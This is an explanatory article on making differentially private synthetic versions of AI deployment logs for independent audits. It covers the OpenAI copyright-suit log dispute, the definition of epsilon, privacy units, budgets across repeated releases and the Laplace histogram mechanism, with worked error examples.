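# Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Third-Party Audits of AI Systems

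## Deployment logs, outside audits and differential privacy

A company that deploys an AI system usually keeps logs of what the system does. For a chatbot, these deployment logs can include users' prompts, the model's replies, account attributes such as country or language, and any flags raised by automatic safety filters. For a system that scores parole candidates or sorts visa applications, they include the inputs, the decision, and sometimes what happened to the person afterwards. Outsiders need this evidence to find out how the system treats people, but the company has both good and self-serving reasons not to share it.

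Differentially private synthetic data is one proposed solution. The company runs an algorithm over its logs to generate artificial records that resemble the real ones in chosen respects. The algorithm mathematically limits how much its output can depend on any one person's data. The company then gives outsiders only the artificial records.

The provider, the company that runs the system and holds its logs, can audit itself (a first-party audit) or pay a contractor to do it (a second-party audit). In a third-party audit, the auditor does not answer to the provider and is typically an academic, a journalist or a civil society group. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes third-party audits as widely accepted in principle but rare, mostly because auditors cannot get adequate data.

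### What logs show that tests do not

An auditor without logs can test a model by writing prompts and reading the replies. This shows what the system can do, but not how often it does so or to whom. Those depend on what real people ask the system, which the auditor can only guess.

A copyright suit illustrates the difference between testing a model and examining its deployment logs. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and one disputed point is how often the chatbot reproduces their articles word for word. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert sent prompts about 710 randomly selected works and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. He then tried over 9,400 adversarial prompts against 19 works, and the model reproduced 2.3% of their text on average. Experts for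 some of the publishers used more than 250 million prompts and, according to OpenAI, extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works. These results range from zero to a few per cent, depending on how hard the tester tried to extract text, and none of them measures how often actual users received copied articles. To measure that, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million real conversations and found 24 verbatim copies, a rate of 0.00012%.

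That is one side's brief in an ongoing dispute, and PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) notes that the court had not ruled when OpenAI repeated the figure in late October. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts also arrived at tiny rates. But the publishers dispute the underlying evidence. In a July motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, making them unsearchable, and forced the sample of 20 million on the publishers. The period covered also matters. In March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter against such copying, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. Logs can be used to establish how often something happens only for the period they cover,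 and only if nobody has tampered with the selection.

Logs matter even more for systems that make decisions about people. The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, by comparing its true and false positive rates between racial groups. A false positive here is a defendant the tool marked as likely to reoffend who then did not. An auditor can't calculate these rates by querying the model alone, because the calculation requires records that link each prediction to a group and a later outcome. Zaccour and colleagues call such comparisons group parity metrics, and auditors often start with them because they help auditors decide where to look further.

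### Why providers withhold them

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, attribute providers' reluctance to share data to privacy law, organisational secrecy and commercial interest. They point out that finance has regulated auditors with a legal right to information, while AI has no equivalent. Providers therefore mostly set the terms of access. A provider can even benefit from releasing poor data, because it looks cooperative while the disparities stay hidden. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list outside access to user logs among the field's unsolved technical problems.

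The contents of the logs suggest that privacy is a real reason for withholding them, and not just an excuse for protecting commercial interests. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. People use the chatbot as a therapist or a friend, and the prompts sometimes included intimate details. The contractors saw no usernames, and OpenAI said it tried to strip personal information first, but it conceded that sensitive details could still get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that reviewers could see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes hinted at where the person lived. OpenAI also warns on the page for its filtering model that the model can miss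 uncommon identifiers.

A federal court in New York had already faced the same problem in the dispute over the 20 million chats. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million, the publishers asked the court for 120 million, and the two sides settled on 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI offered instead to search the sample itself, hand over only the chats that matched the publishers' works, and describe the rest using automatic classifiers. The publishers wanted the whole sample, and in November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that the judges found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details,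 and a protective order restricting how the parties may use the material.

OpenAI's objection deserves consideration even from readers who distrust the company's motives. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) says the sample of 20 million chats was drawn at random from two years of consumer conversations. The publishers' expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations had any particular connection to the case, or 200 to 1,200 chats in the sample. Nearly all the others came from people with no stake in the suit and no chance to object. OpenAI (2025) listed letters to partners, immigration status, personal finances and trading strategies as things such people write about. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company has since complied with the order, under access controls that should prevent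 the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material.

But the offer to search on the publishers' behalf had a weakness. As Data Privacy and Security Insider observes, when one party controls the tools, the index and the matching rules, the other can argue that it cannot check whether the results are complete or test a different hypothesis. An auditor faces the same choice between asking the provider for answers and holding data of its own, but most auditors, unlike the publishers, have no court that can compel the provider to cooperate.

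### Why removing names does not protect people

De-identification deletes identifiers such as names, contact details and account numbers, but leaves private information that doesn't identify anyone. For example, a conversation can still describe someone's debts after their name is deleted. OpenAI told the court that its process was not designed to catch confidential source code, medical details or financial information.

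The data that remains can also identify the person. OpenAI's brief cites the best-known case. In August 2006, the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users with their names removed, and two New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches. People search for things connected with their own lives, so enough of their searches together can identify them.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey written mainly by Google researchers, calls the general method a data linkage attack. An attacker matches an anonymous dataset against outside information to recover identities or sensitive attributes. Whoever releases the data cannot know what outside information exists now or will exist in ten years. A scrubbing rule protects only against the attacks its author thought of, so data released for an audit needs a limit on disclosure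 that holds whatever the attacker already knows.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of the algorithm that produces a release, not of the release itself, so nobody can certify a file as differentially private by reading it.

The definition starts from a pair of neighbouring datasets: two datasets that differ by adding or removing one person's data. Let D and D′ be neighbours, and let M be a randomized algorithm, one that makes random choices as it runs and so can give different outputs on the same input. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

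Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The letter e is the constant 2.718…, and epsilon (ε), also called the privacy budget, is a number the provider picks. The probabilities come only from the algorithm's own random choices, in practice the random noise it adds to what it computes. The guarantee doesn't depend on the people in the data being typical or the attacker being ignorant. Since D and D′ can trade places, leaving a person out can neither raise nor lower the chance of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε.

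This limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose someone wants to know whether a particular woman is in the table, and starts with some odds that she is. After the release, they use Bayes' rule to update those odds, multiplying them by the probability of the published output if she is in the table divided by its probability if she is not. Differential privacy keeps that ratio between e^(-ε) and e^ε. With ε = 1, the odds can grow or shrink by a factor of at most 2.718. An attacker who starts at even odds, or 50%, can end up no higher than 73% and no lower than 27%.

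| Epsilon | Largest factor on the odds | A 50% belief can rise to | A 1% belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

These are upper bounds, and a real attack may fall far short of them. At epsilon = 10, though, the bound is so high that the proof alone guarantees almost no privacy.

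An attacker may already know that the woman is in the table and want to learn the value of one of her fields, such as whether a safety filter ever flagged her. The two datasets to compare then differ by a replacement, which is one removal plus one addition, so the general cap is e^ε applied twice. At epsilon = 1 this is about 7.4, enough to raise a 50% belief to 88%. Particular algorithms often do better than this, but it is still worth asking which notion of neighbour a quoted epsilon assumes.

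The rest of this section relies on two consequences of the definition. The first, called post-processing, is that anything computed from a differentially private output, without going back to the real data, is private at the same epsilon. If g is a later calculation, it gives a certain answer exactly when M's output falls in the set of outputs leading to that answer, and the inequality already covers every set. An auditor can therefore analyse a private release ten thousand times, merge it with other data, or publish it without weakening the privacy guarantee for the people in the logs.

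The other is composition, which is less convenient. If a provider makes one release at epsilon ε₁ and another from the same data at ε₂, the two together are private at ε₁ + ε₂, because the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply. This holds even when the provider designs the second release after seeing the first. Four releases about the same people, each at a respectable epsilon = 1, amount to epsilon = 4, and the table shows how that affects a coin toss. Epsilon is called a budget because each new use of the real data uses up some of it, and none can be recovered.

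Many practical algorithms meet a slightly weaker condition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. A probability can then exceed the e^ε limit by at most δ, which is usually set far below one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

Differential privacy limits what a release reveals about a person *because their record was included*. By design, it does not hide facts about groups. Suppose a private release shows that a benefits system rejects applicants from one district twice as often as everyone else. A reader who knows that a certain man lives there learns something about his prospects, but would have learned the same thing had his record been left out. This suits audits, because auditors are looking for facts about groups. However, it also means that the guarantee does not protect a provider's commercial secrets. An embarrassing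 failure rate is a fact about the whole table, so a good private release will reveal it.

Zaccour and colleagues name LinkedIn, Meta, Apple and the US Census Bureau among the organizations that use differential privacy, mainly to publish statistics. Published statistics cover only the questions that the publisher chose to answer, but auditors often want rows that they can filter, group and feed to their own programs.

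### Synthetic data

A synthetic dataset is a set of artificial records made to resemble real ones in chosen respects, and the algorithm that produces it is a synthesizer. Some synthetic data is made without real records, as when a provider asks a language model to invent customer complaints. Ponomareva and colleagues note that without real data it is hard to make such records faithful or even to tell whether they are. An invented log cannot serve as evidence of what a system did, so for audits the synthesizer has to learn from the real log.

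Synthetic data can still expose real people. Ponomareva and colleagues call it "a common and dangerous misconception" that such data is private by nature. Generative models memorize some of their training data and can output near-copies of real records. In an extreme case, a program could pick real rows at random and print them under new serial numbers, producing a table that looks artificial but exposes everyone in it. Even when no row matches a real one, the dataset's totals may reveal information about someone.

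The remedy is to require the synthesizer itself to satisfy the inequality above. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the same epsilon then covers every row the synthesizer generates and everything an auditor does with those rows. This guarantees privacy but not accuracy. A synthesizer that ignores the logs and prints random rows is perfectly private, with an epsilon of zero, but its output is useless to the auditor. Zaccour and colleagues doubt that synthetic data is fit for audits at all, because the datasets they tested tended to understate disparities between groups. Quantitative analysis is needed to determine whether a private release can also be accurate about what an auditor wants to measure.

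### A running example

Suppose a provider with 1,000,000 users has reduced its logs to a table with one row, or record, per user. Real logs hold many entries per person, so combining them into one row ensures that protecting a row protects the whole user. Every record has the same yes/no fields, which might include whether the user writes in a language other than English, whether they ever asked about a medical problem, whether a safety filter flagged them, and whether the system refused a request. A small version of the table has 20 fields and a large one has 40. The provider wants to release a synthetic version of the table at epsilon = 1.

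Publishing this table would be reckless even though it contains no names. Twenty yes/no fields allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, patterns of answers, which is about one per user. If the answers were independent coin flips, roughly 39% of users would have a pattern that nobody else shared. With 40 fields there are about 1.1 trillion patterns, and practically every user would be unique. Real answers are correlated, so the true shares would be lower. But someone who knew a dozen facts about an acquaintance could often find that person's row and read the remaining answers.

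The auditor mostly wants averages, such as the share of users whom the system refused. The provider publishes the total number of users, 1,000,000, outside the privacy guarantee, and every average is a count divided by that total. The denominator stays fixed even when the definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ by one user. Adding or removing a user therefore changes any count by at most 1 and any average by at most one millionth. This largest possible change between neighbouring datasets is the quantity's sensitivity. Because it is so small here, a little noise may hide one user without obscuring the result.

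To calculate a rate within a group, such as how often the system refuses people who do not write in English, the auditor divides one average over the whole table by another. If 12% of all users write in another language, and 0.6% of all users write in another language and have been refused, the refusal rate in that group is 0.6 divided by 12, or 5%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the 0.6% would put that rate anywhere from about 4.2% to 5.8%, so an error that looks negligible across a million users can matter a good deal for a small group.

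## Preparing the logs and setting the privacy budget

### Messages, conversations or users

The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ by one person's data, but a raw log is organized into messages, conversations, and accounts rather than people. The provider can apply the definition at any of these levels. The level it picks, called the privacy unit, changes the protection that a given epsilon provides.

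Suppose the provider treats each conversation as one record and releases the data at epsilon = 1. A user with one conversation is protected at that level. But removing a user with 200 conversations means removing 200 records, each of which can change the probability of an output by up to a factor of e. Her epsilon is therefore 200, and e^200 is about 10^87, too large a bound to protect her in practice. An attacker would still struggle to tell whether she had one particular conversation, but might well learn that she asks about the same illness every week.

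In draft guidelines, NIST (2023), the US standards agency, similarly explains that protecting single events in website logs hides one visit to a page but not repeat visits. NIST considers the privacy unit in many ways more important than epsilon, and recommends protecting all of a user's data by default.

Even then, the provider protects accounts rather than people, because it rarely knows which accounts belong to the same person. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that this weakens the guarantee only gradually. For example, someone with two accounts, each protected at epsilon = 1, is protected at epsilon = 2 overall.

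Conversations that concern several people are harder to protect. In a group chat, the provider can attribute the conversation to everyone who took part, so removing one person removes every conversation they were in. If it attributes each message only to its sender, secrets in messages a person received may go unprotected. Users also write about people who have no account. If five relatives each tell the chatbot about a sixth relative's illness, protecting each user at epsilon = 1 protects that fact only at epsilon = 5. No provider can label every person mentioned in its logs, so it should at least disclose this gap.

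### Capping contributions

A provider that wants to keep conversations as records can protect users by keeping at most b conversations per user, picked at random, and discarding the rest. Removing a user then removes at most b records, so running the synthesizer at epsilon = 1/b per conversation gives each user epsilon = 1. The noise in each count grows in proportion to b, so a cap of 200 conversations per user requires forty times as much noise as a cap of 5.

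A low cap on conversations per user reduces the noise needed for a given epsilon, but it biases the data towards light users. Suppose 990,000 users have 5 conversations each and 10,000 users have 200 each. The system refuses 2% of the light users' conversations and 10% of the heavy users', or 4.3% overall. With a cap of 5, the heavy users' share of the conversations falls from 29% to 1%, and the overall refusal rate appears to be 2.1%. A larger epsilon would not correct this, because capping introduces the error before the provider adds noise.

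Group conversations complicate the selection because each one counts towards every participant's cap. Ponomareva and colleagues describe an algorithm that works in rounds and keeps a conversation only if all its participants propose it. Large group chats are probably the most likely to be left out.

Choosing the cap can itself use private data. Ponomareva and colleagues mention the median number of records per user as a reasonable cap for one training method, but computing the median requires the logs. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* (Desfontaines, 2021) describes how Facebook chose caps for a dataset about shared web links. Facebook calculated the 99th percentile of each type of action with differential privacy, but Facebook's paper does not report how much of the budget this used. Facebook then set the noise so that 96.6% of users had an epsilon of 1.69 across all the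 statistics, while the most active users got weaker protection.

The running example needs no such cap because it combines everything a user did into one record. But this makes a group that uses the system more seem to get worse treatment. If a system refuses 2% of conversations at random, it will refuse about 10% of users with 5 conversations at least once, and 98% of users with 200. Adding a field that marks heavy users lets the auditor compare people with similar usage.

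### Choosing and coding the fields

Every additional yes/no field doubles the number of possible patterns and gives the synthesizer more relationships to reproduce with the same budget, which is a good reason to limit the number of fields. However, auditors cannot examine a field that the provider left out. Without a language field, for example, they cannot use the synthetic records to measure how often the system refuses people who do not write in English. Auditors should therefore see the proposed list of fields and ask for changes before the release, partly because a provider could choose fields that hide problems.

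The provider must also list each field's possible values without looking at the private data. Suppose it adds a country field and lists only the countries that occur in the logs. If exactly one user lives in Tuvalu, the name "Tuvalu" in the list reveals that user's presence. The probability that the name appears is positive with that user and zero without them, so the ratio between the two is infinite and no finite ε bounds it. NIST notes that building such a list from the data is possible under (ε, δ)-differential privacy but not under the stricter ε-differential privacy. The simple solution is to use a public list of all countries, including those with no users.

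Dropping rare values after looking at the data causes the same problem. Desfontaines notes that Facebook's pandemic mobility maps left out regions with fewer than 300 users, apparently without using differential privacy for that step.

Numerical fields need to be divided into ranges, and poorly chosen ranges can distort the data badly. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of capital gains in a well-known income dataset. The values run from 0 to 100,000, but 91% of them are 0. If the provider divides this span into 100 equal ranges and later replaces each range with its midpoint, most people appear to have gained 500. An algorithm can fit the ranges to the data, but it has to do so with differential privacy, which uses some of the privacy budget. A provider that knows in advance that most values will be zero can give zero its own range without using any of the budget.

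Conversations also have to be classified, for example by whether a user "ever asked about a medical problem". A classifier that the provider fixed beforehand uses no privacy budget, because it handles each user's data separately, but training one on the same logs does. Google's published epsilon of 2.19 for its statistics on vaccination searches excludes the budget for classifying the queries, which Desfontaines says is not public.

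### How large epsilon should be

No theorem determines the right epsilon. When NIST announced the final version of its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), co-author Gary Howarth said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". The draft version reports a consensus that values of 1 or less give strong privacy in most cases. It adds that many deployments use values up to 20, and that experiments show values near the top of that range do not always protect people.

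Ponomareva and colleagues are more permissive, calling epsilon values up to 1 strong, values up to 10 reasonable, and anything above 10 weak or meaningless by itself. In *DPolicy*, Küchler, Viand and colleagues (2025) argue that from about 7 upwards the mathematical guarantee no longer meaningfully limits the worst-case attacker. At epsilon = 7, an attacker's suspicion can rise from 1% to 92%, which supports their argument. Ponomareva and colleagues strongly encourage providers to run privacy tests, which attack the release to look for leaks, when epsilon is between 1 and 10. A provider that picks 8 is relying largely on those attacks failing.

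Desfontaines's list shows how widely real deployments vary:

| Release | Epsilon | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | 0.2 | A user |
| Wikimedia, page views since February 2023 | 0.72 | One user's activity in one day |
| Google, searches about symptoms | 1.68 | One user's activity in one day |
| LinkedIn, estimates of race and ethnicity for measuring bias | 4.5 | A user |
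| Israel's Ministry of Health, synthetic birth records | 9.98 | A birth |
| Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration, synthetic records on human trafficking | 12 | A victim |
| LinkedIn, reports on hiring | 28.8 | One change of job |

Comparing these numbers requires the last column. Google's 1.68 is lower than LinkedIn's 4.5, but it adds up to 613 over a year for someone who contributes every day. The two synthetic datasets have epsilons of about 10 and 12, so a provider that releases synthetic records at epsilon = 1 per user sets a much stricter limit. Microsoft achieved 0.2, but its dataset reports only the share of users with fast internet, which is far simpler than imitating 20 fields at once.

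If the algorithm uses (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the provider must also choose delta, which has to be small. NIST's draft gives the example of an algorithm that publishes one random person's full record, which meets the definition if delta is greater than one divided by the number of people. With 1,000,000 users, a delta of 0.00001 would allow a provider to publish ten complete records. One common rule sets delta to n^(-1.1) for n users, which is about 0.00000025 here.

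A provider can estimate how accurate the synthetic data would be at each epsilon by experimenting on public data, without using any of the privacy budget. Israel's health ministry did this with American birth records, the only open dataset of births its team could find. For cases where no similar data is public, Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Do You Really Need Public Data?*, had language models generate records from only the fields' names, types and permitted values. These records were somewhat useful for tuning synthesizers but gave mixed results for choosing epsilon.

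### Repeated releases and several auditors

Auditors will want new data, for instance to check whether a provider has fixed a problem. If the provider publishes a table every month at epsilon = 1, the epsilons add up to 12 after a year for a user who appears in every table. At that level, someone with a 1% suspicion about the user can become 99.9% sure.

To keep the yearly total epsilon at 1, the provider could run each monthly release at epsilon = 1/12, with twelve times as much noise. Or it could rotate users, putting each person in only one month's table. Each table would then cover about 83,000 users at epsilon = 1. But each user would affect an average twelve times as much, so the averages would be as noisy as in the first option and would also have sampling error. Quarterly or yearly tables may serve auditors better than noisy monthly ones.

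According to Küchler and colleagues, organisations that publish regularly often protect only one month or one day of a user's activity at a time. This keeps the reported epsilon low, but it assumes that nobody can easily link the releases. NIST's draft warns that a monthly limit does not protect activities that recur every month. Many of the sensitive things people tell a chatbot, such as debts or a chronic illness, recur.

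Privacy loss also adds up when reporting periods overlap. LinkedIn publishes its hiring reports monthly, but each covers three months, so one job change enters three reports. Desfontaines therefore tripled the published epsilon. A related report on skills covers five years, and for a user whose skills never change, the total epsilon eventually reaches 6.

Sharing one synthetic dataset with fifty auditors uses no more of the privacy budget than sharing it with one, because copying is post-processing. If each auditor gets a different dataset, the budget has to cover all the datasets together, because the auditors might pool their files. LinkedIn's tool for marketers lets each analyst use an epsilon of up to 34.9 a month, so two who pool their results could reach a combined 69.8. A contract can forbid pooling, but privacy then depends on people obeying it. It is safer to collect the auditors'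 requests and make one release for all of them.

Küchler and colleagues show the danger of judging releases separately. If independent attacks on two releases each give an attacker 75% confidence that someone is in the data, together they give 90%. Their system, DPolicy, checks every planned release against several rules at once, such as one limit for each user and a tighter one for a single sensitive field. The tighter limit matters because some synthesizers select what to measure as they run, and may use much of the budget on one field.

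The privacy accounts should include failed attempts and tuning. A provider that makes five synthetic tables at epsilon = 1, compares them with the real logs and publishes the best one can no longer claim an epsilon of 1. Ponomareva and colleagues doubt that companies can yet give one meaningful total for everything they do with user data, but recommend recording which data went into each release and how. An audit programme is more manageable because the provider can fix the schedule and the yearly total in advance. But that total does not cover data that leaves the company without differential privacy, such as chats that a court orders it to produce.

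### What to publish with the data

Google shared mobility data with researchers at epsilon = 0.66. According to Desfontaines, this privacy guarantee covered only whether a user travelled between two particular areas in a given week. The original paper did not say so explicitly, and readers could have thought the guarantee covered a user's whole history. Google's researchers published a clarification after others pointed this out.

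Good documentation also lets outsiders catch mistakes. A paper on energy data from the company OhmConnect reported an epsilon of 0.843. Because it also gave the sampling rate and the epsilon before sampling, Desfontaines could repeat the calculation and found that the correct value was 4.72.

There is still no settled format for such documentation. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, propose that NIST host a public database with a standard card for each deployment. A version run by OpenDP, an open-source project led from Harvard, had more than 30 entries in December 2025. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, found that even registries do not always label the privacy unit clearly. For the small version of the running example, the documentation could look like this:

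| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit of protection | One account, with everything it did during the year |
| Neighbouring datasets | Differ by adding or removing one account |
| Epsilon and delta | 1 and 0, including all tuning on the real logs |
| Other releases about these users | None this year |
| Sample size | 1,000,000 accounts, an exact count published outside the guarantee |
| Cap | One record per account, combining all its conversations |
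| Fields | 20 yes/no fields, with definitions fixed before processing the logs |
| Statistics measured | Counts for all 190 pairs of fields |

If the provider used another variant of differential privacy, it should report that variant's own parameter too. For example, zero-concentrated differential privacy uses a parameter called rho. In NIST's draft, a guarantee of rho = 0.1 converts to an epsilon of 1.45 or 4.39, depending on the delta the provider picks. An auditor who knows rho can redo the conversion at any delta.

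A provider that caps contributions should also say how it picked the records it kept. The share of conversations it discarded would help an auditor judge the resulting bias, but that share comes from the private logs, so the provider has to set aside some of the privacy budget to publish it.

The accuracy of synthetic data depends partly on which statistics the synthesizer measures. Ponomareva and colleagues note that a synthesizer generally has no accuracy guarantee for questions it was not built to answer. The synthesizer in the table above measured pairs of fields, but the refusal rate among people who wrote in a language other than English and asked about a medical problem involves three fields. An auditor should treat the synthetic answer to that question with caution.

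## Adding noise to counts with the Laplace mechanism

The provider now has a table with one record per user and a target for epsilon, but it still needs an algorithm that satisfies the definition of differential privacy. The simplest one adds random noise to counts. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith, 2006) introduced the definition, under the name ε-indistinguishability, and shows how much noise is enough to satisfy it.

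### How much noise a count needs

The amount of noise depends on sensitivity. For a list of numbers f(D), the sensitivity Δ is the largest possible sum of the absolute changes in those numbers between neighbouring datasets. A single count has a sensitivity of 1. A list of 20 counts, one for the "yes" answers in each field, has a sensitivity of 20, because one user could have answered yes in every field.

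The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. With scale b, its density at y is

(1/2b) × e^(−|y|/b).

Laplace noise of scale b has an average absolute value of b and a standard deviation of b√2, and its absolute value exceeds t × b with probability e^(−t). The Laplace mechanism adds independent Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε to each number in f(D) and publishes the results.

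Suppose the provider publishes only the number of users whom the system refused, at epsilon = 1. The noise then has scale 1, so the published count is off by one user on average. It is off by more than 3 about 5% of the time, and by more than 10 about once in 22,000 releases. The noise would have the same scale with a thousand users or a billion, so the method suits large datasets.

The privacy proof is short. For a single number, the density of the output z is (ε/2Δ) × e^(−ε|z − f(D)|/Δ) when the data is D, and the same expression with f(D′) when the data is D′. Dividing the first by the second gives

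e^(ε(|z − f(D′)| − |z − f(D)|)/Δ) ≤ e^(ε|f(D) − f(D′)|/Δ) ≤ e^ε.

The first step uses the triangle inequality, and the second holds because f(D) and f(D′) differ by at most Δ. Since the bound holds at every z, it also holds for the probability of any set of outputs, which is what the definition requires. For a list of numbers, the ratios multiply, so the exponents add, and their total is at most ε because Δ limits the sum of the changes.

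The proof assumes exact real numbers, but ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds them. Rounding can make an output possible with D but impossible with D′, which the definition doesn't allow for any finite epsilon. *Differential Privacy on Finite Computers* (Balcer and Vadhan, 2017) gives algorithms for tables of counts that avoid real-number arithmetic. The algorithms' largest error in any cell matches that of Laplace noise up to a constant factor.

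### From noisy counts to artificial records

The simplest synthesizer applies this mechanism to a full table of counts, or histogram, with one cell for every possible pattern of answers:

1. Count the users in every cell, including the empty ones.
2. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each count.
3. Set negative counts to zero and round the rest to whole numbers.
4. Write out that many copies of each pattern.

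With 20 yes/no fields, this means publishing 1,048,576 noisy counts, but the whole table uses only one epsilon of privacy budget. Each user has exactly one pattern, so adding or removing a user changes one cell's count by 1 and leaves the others alone. The sensitivity of the entire table is therefore 1. The 20 single-field counts above would need noise of scale 20, even though there are far fewer of them, because one user can affect them all. Steps 3 and 4 use only the noisy counts, so they are post-processing and don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

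Earlier methods treated each cell as a separate question, and Dwork and colleagues point out that the noise in each cell then grew with the square root of the number of cells. That would mean about 1,000 times as much noise here. Their paper gives a histogram's sensitivity as 2 rather than 1 because it forms neighbouring datasets by replacing one person, which can lower one cell's count by 1 and raise another's by 1.

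### Why more fields mean more error

Each cell is accurate to within a few users, but auditors rarely ask about single cells. The number of users who write in a language other than English is the sum of all the cells where that field is "yes", which is half the table. Each cell's noise has a variance of 2/ε², and independent variances add up, so a question covering m cells has noise with a standard deviation of √(2m)/ε. At epsilon = 1, before the provider removes any negative counts, questions covering half the table have this much noise:

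| Fields | Cells | Standard deviation, in users | Share of 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 0.003% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 32,768 | 3.3% |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1,048,576 | 105% |

Every two extra fields double the noise. With 20 fields, the auditor can measure a broad share to about a tenth of a percentage point. With 40 fields, the noise is larger than the number of users, so the answer is useless.

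The noise depends on how many cells a question covers, not on how many users are in them, so it distorts the results for small groups most. In the earlier example, 120,000 users write in another language and the system refused 6,000 of them, or 5%. The count of refused users in this group covers a quarter of the cells, so its noise has a standard deviation of 724, or about 0.6 percentage points in the refusal rate. For a group of 2,000 users, the same standard deviation would be more than a third of the group.

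Asking many questions adds little error. If an auditor asked a million questions, each covering half of a table with 20 fields, and chose them without looking at the noisy counts, the worst error would probably be around five standard deviations, or 0.5% of users. Lowering epsilon adds much more error. Monthly tables at epsilon = 1/12, for example, would raise the standard deviation with 20 fields from 0.1% to 1.2% of users.

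### Records that match nobody

So far, random positive noise in some cells has cancelled negative noise in others. Setting negative counts to zero ends this cancellation. An empty cell gets positive noise half the time, averaging 1 at epsilon = 1, and otherwise goes to zero. It therefore gains half a record on average, or 0.48 after rounding. If nearly all the cells are empty, 20 fields produce about 520,000 invented records on top of the million real users.

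Cells with users in them gain fewer records than empty ones. Before rounding, a cell with c users gains e^(−c)/2 records on average, which is 0.18 for one user and 0.003 for five. A million users are too few to put five in each of a million cells, and even if they were spread as evenly as possible, the table would gain about 208,000 records.

The invented records are spread evenly over the empty patterns, so about half of them have "yes" in any given field. This pulls every rate towards 50%, with a larger effect on small groups. Suppose the million users share 3,000 patterns, with about 333 users in each, and the system refuses exactly 5% of English writers and exactly 5% of everyone else. In the synthetic data, the refusal rate is 15% for English writers and 36% for the others, so an auditor would report a large disparity that does not exist.

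### Rescaling and thresholds

The provider publishes the true number of users, so it can see that the synthetic table is too large. Shrinking every count by the same proportion until the total is 1,000,000 corrects the total but none of the rates, because it reduces real and invented records alike.

A better method is to subtract the same amount from every noisy count and then remove the negatives, choosing the amount that makes the final total correct. In the example this amount is about 3.8, so each real pattern loses about four users, but most of the invented records disappear. Another option is a threshold, which sets every count below, say, 10 to zero. An empty cell has about a 1 in 44,000 chance of passing that threshold, so only about 24 of the million empty cells keep a nonzero count.

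The average results for the example are as follows, before rounding. The true refusal rate is 5% in both groups.

| Treatment of the noisy counts | Invented records | Refusal rate, other languages | Refusal rate, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set negatives to zero | 523,000 | 36% | 15% |
| Set negatives to zero, then shrink in proportion | 343,000 | 36% | 15% |
| Subtract 3.8, then set negatives to zero | 11,500 | 7% | 5% |
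| Set counts below 10 to zero | 260 | 5% | 5% |

The threshold looks perfect here only because every real pattern has hundreds of users. A group of 2,000 speakers of a rare language might instead be spread over 500 patterns with four users in each. Each pattern would have about a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold, so the whole group would probably vanish from the synthetic data or survive as a single pattern. If the provider then scaled the total back up to 1,000,000, it would replace these people with extra copies of common patterns. The result would look complete but underrepresent anyone with an unusual combination of answers.

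A different kind of threshold avoids invented patterns altogether. *Differentially Private Release of Hierarchical Origin/Destination Data with a TopDown Approach* (2024) describes a method that adds noise only to the cells that contain someone and then removes the small counts. Without the second step, a pattern held by one user would reveal that user's presence, as the name "Tuvalu" could in a list of countries. The threshold makes this unlikely but not impossible, so the method satisfies only (ε, δ)-differential privacy. At epsilon = 1 and the delta of 0.00000025 suggested earlier, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 33 users. According to the paper, if every count falls below the threshold, every total is zero.

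With 40 fields, there are 1.1 trillion cells, and keeping the expected number of surviving empty cells down to one requires a threshold of about 27. Practically every user may have a unique pattern, in which case the threshold would delete almost everyone. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) gives an algorithm whose running time is nearly proportional to the number of users and barely depends on the number of cells.

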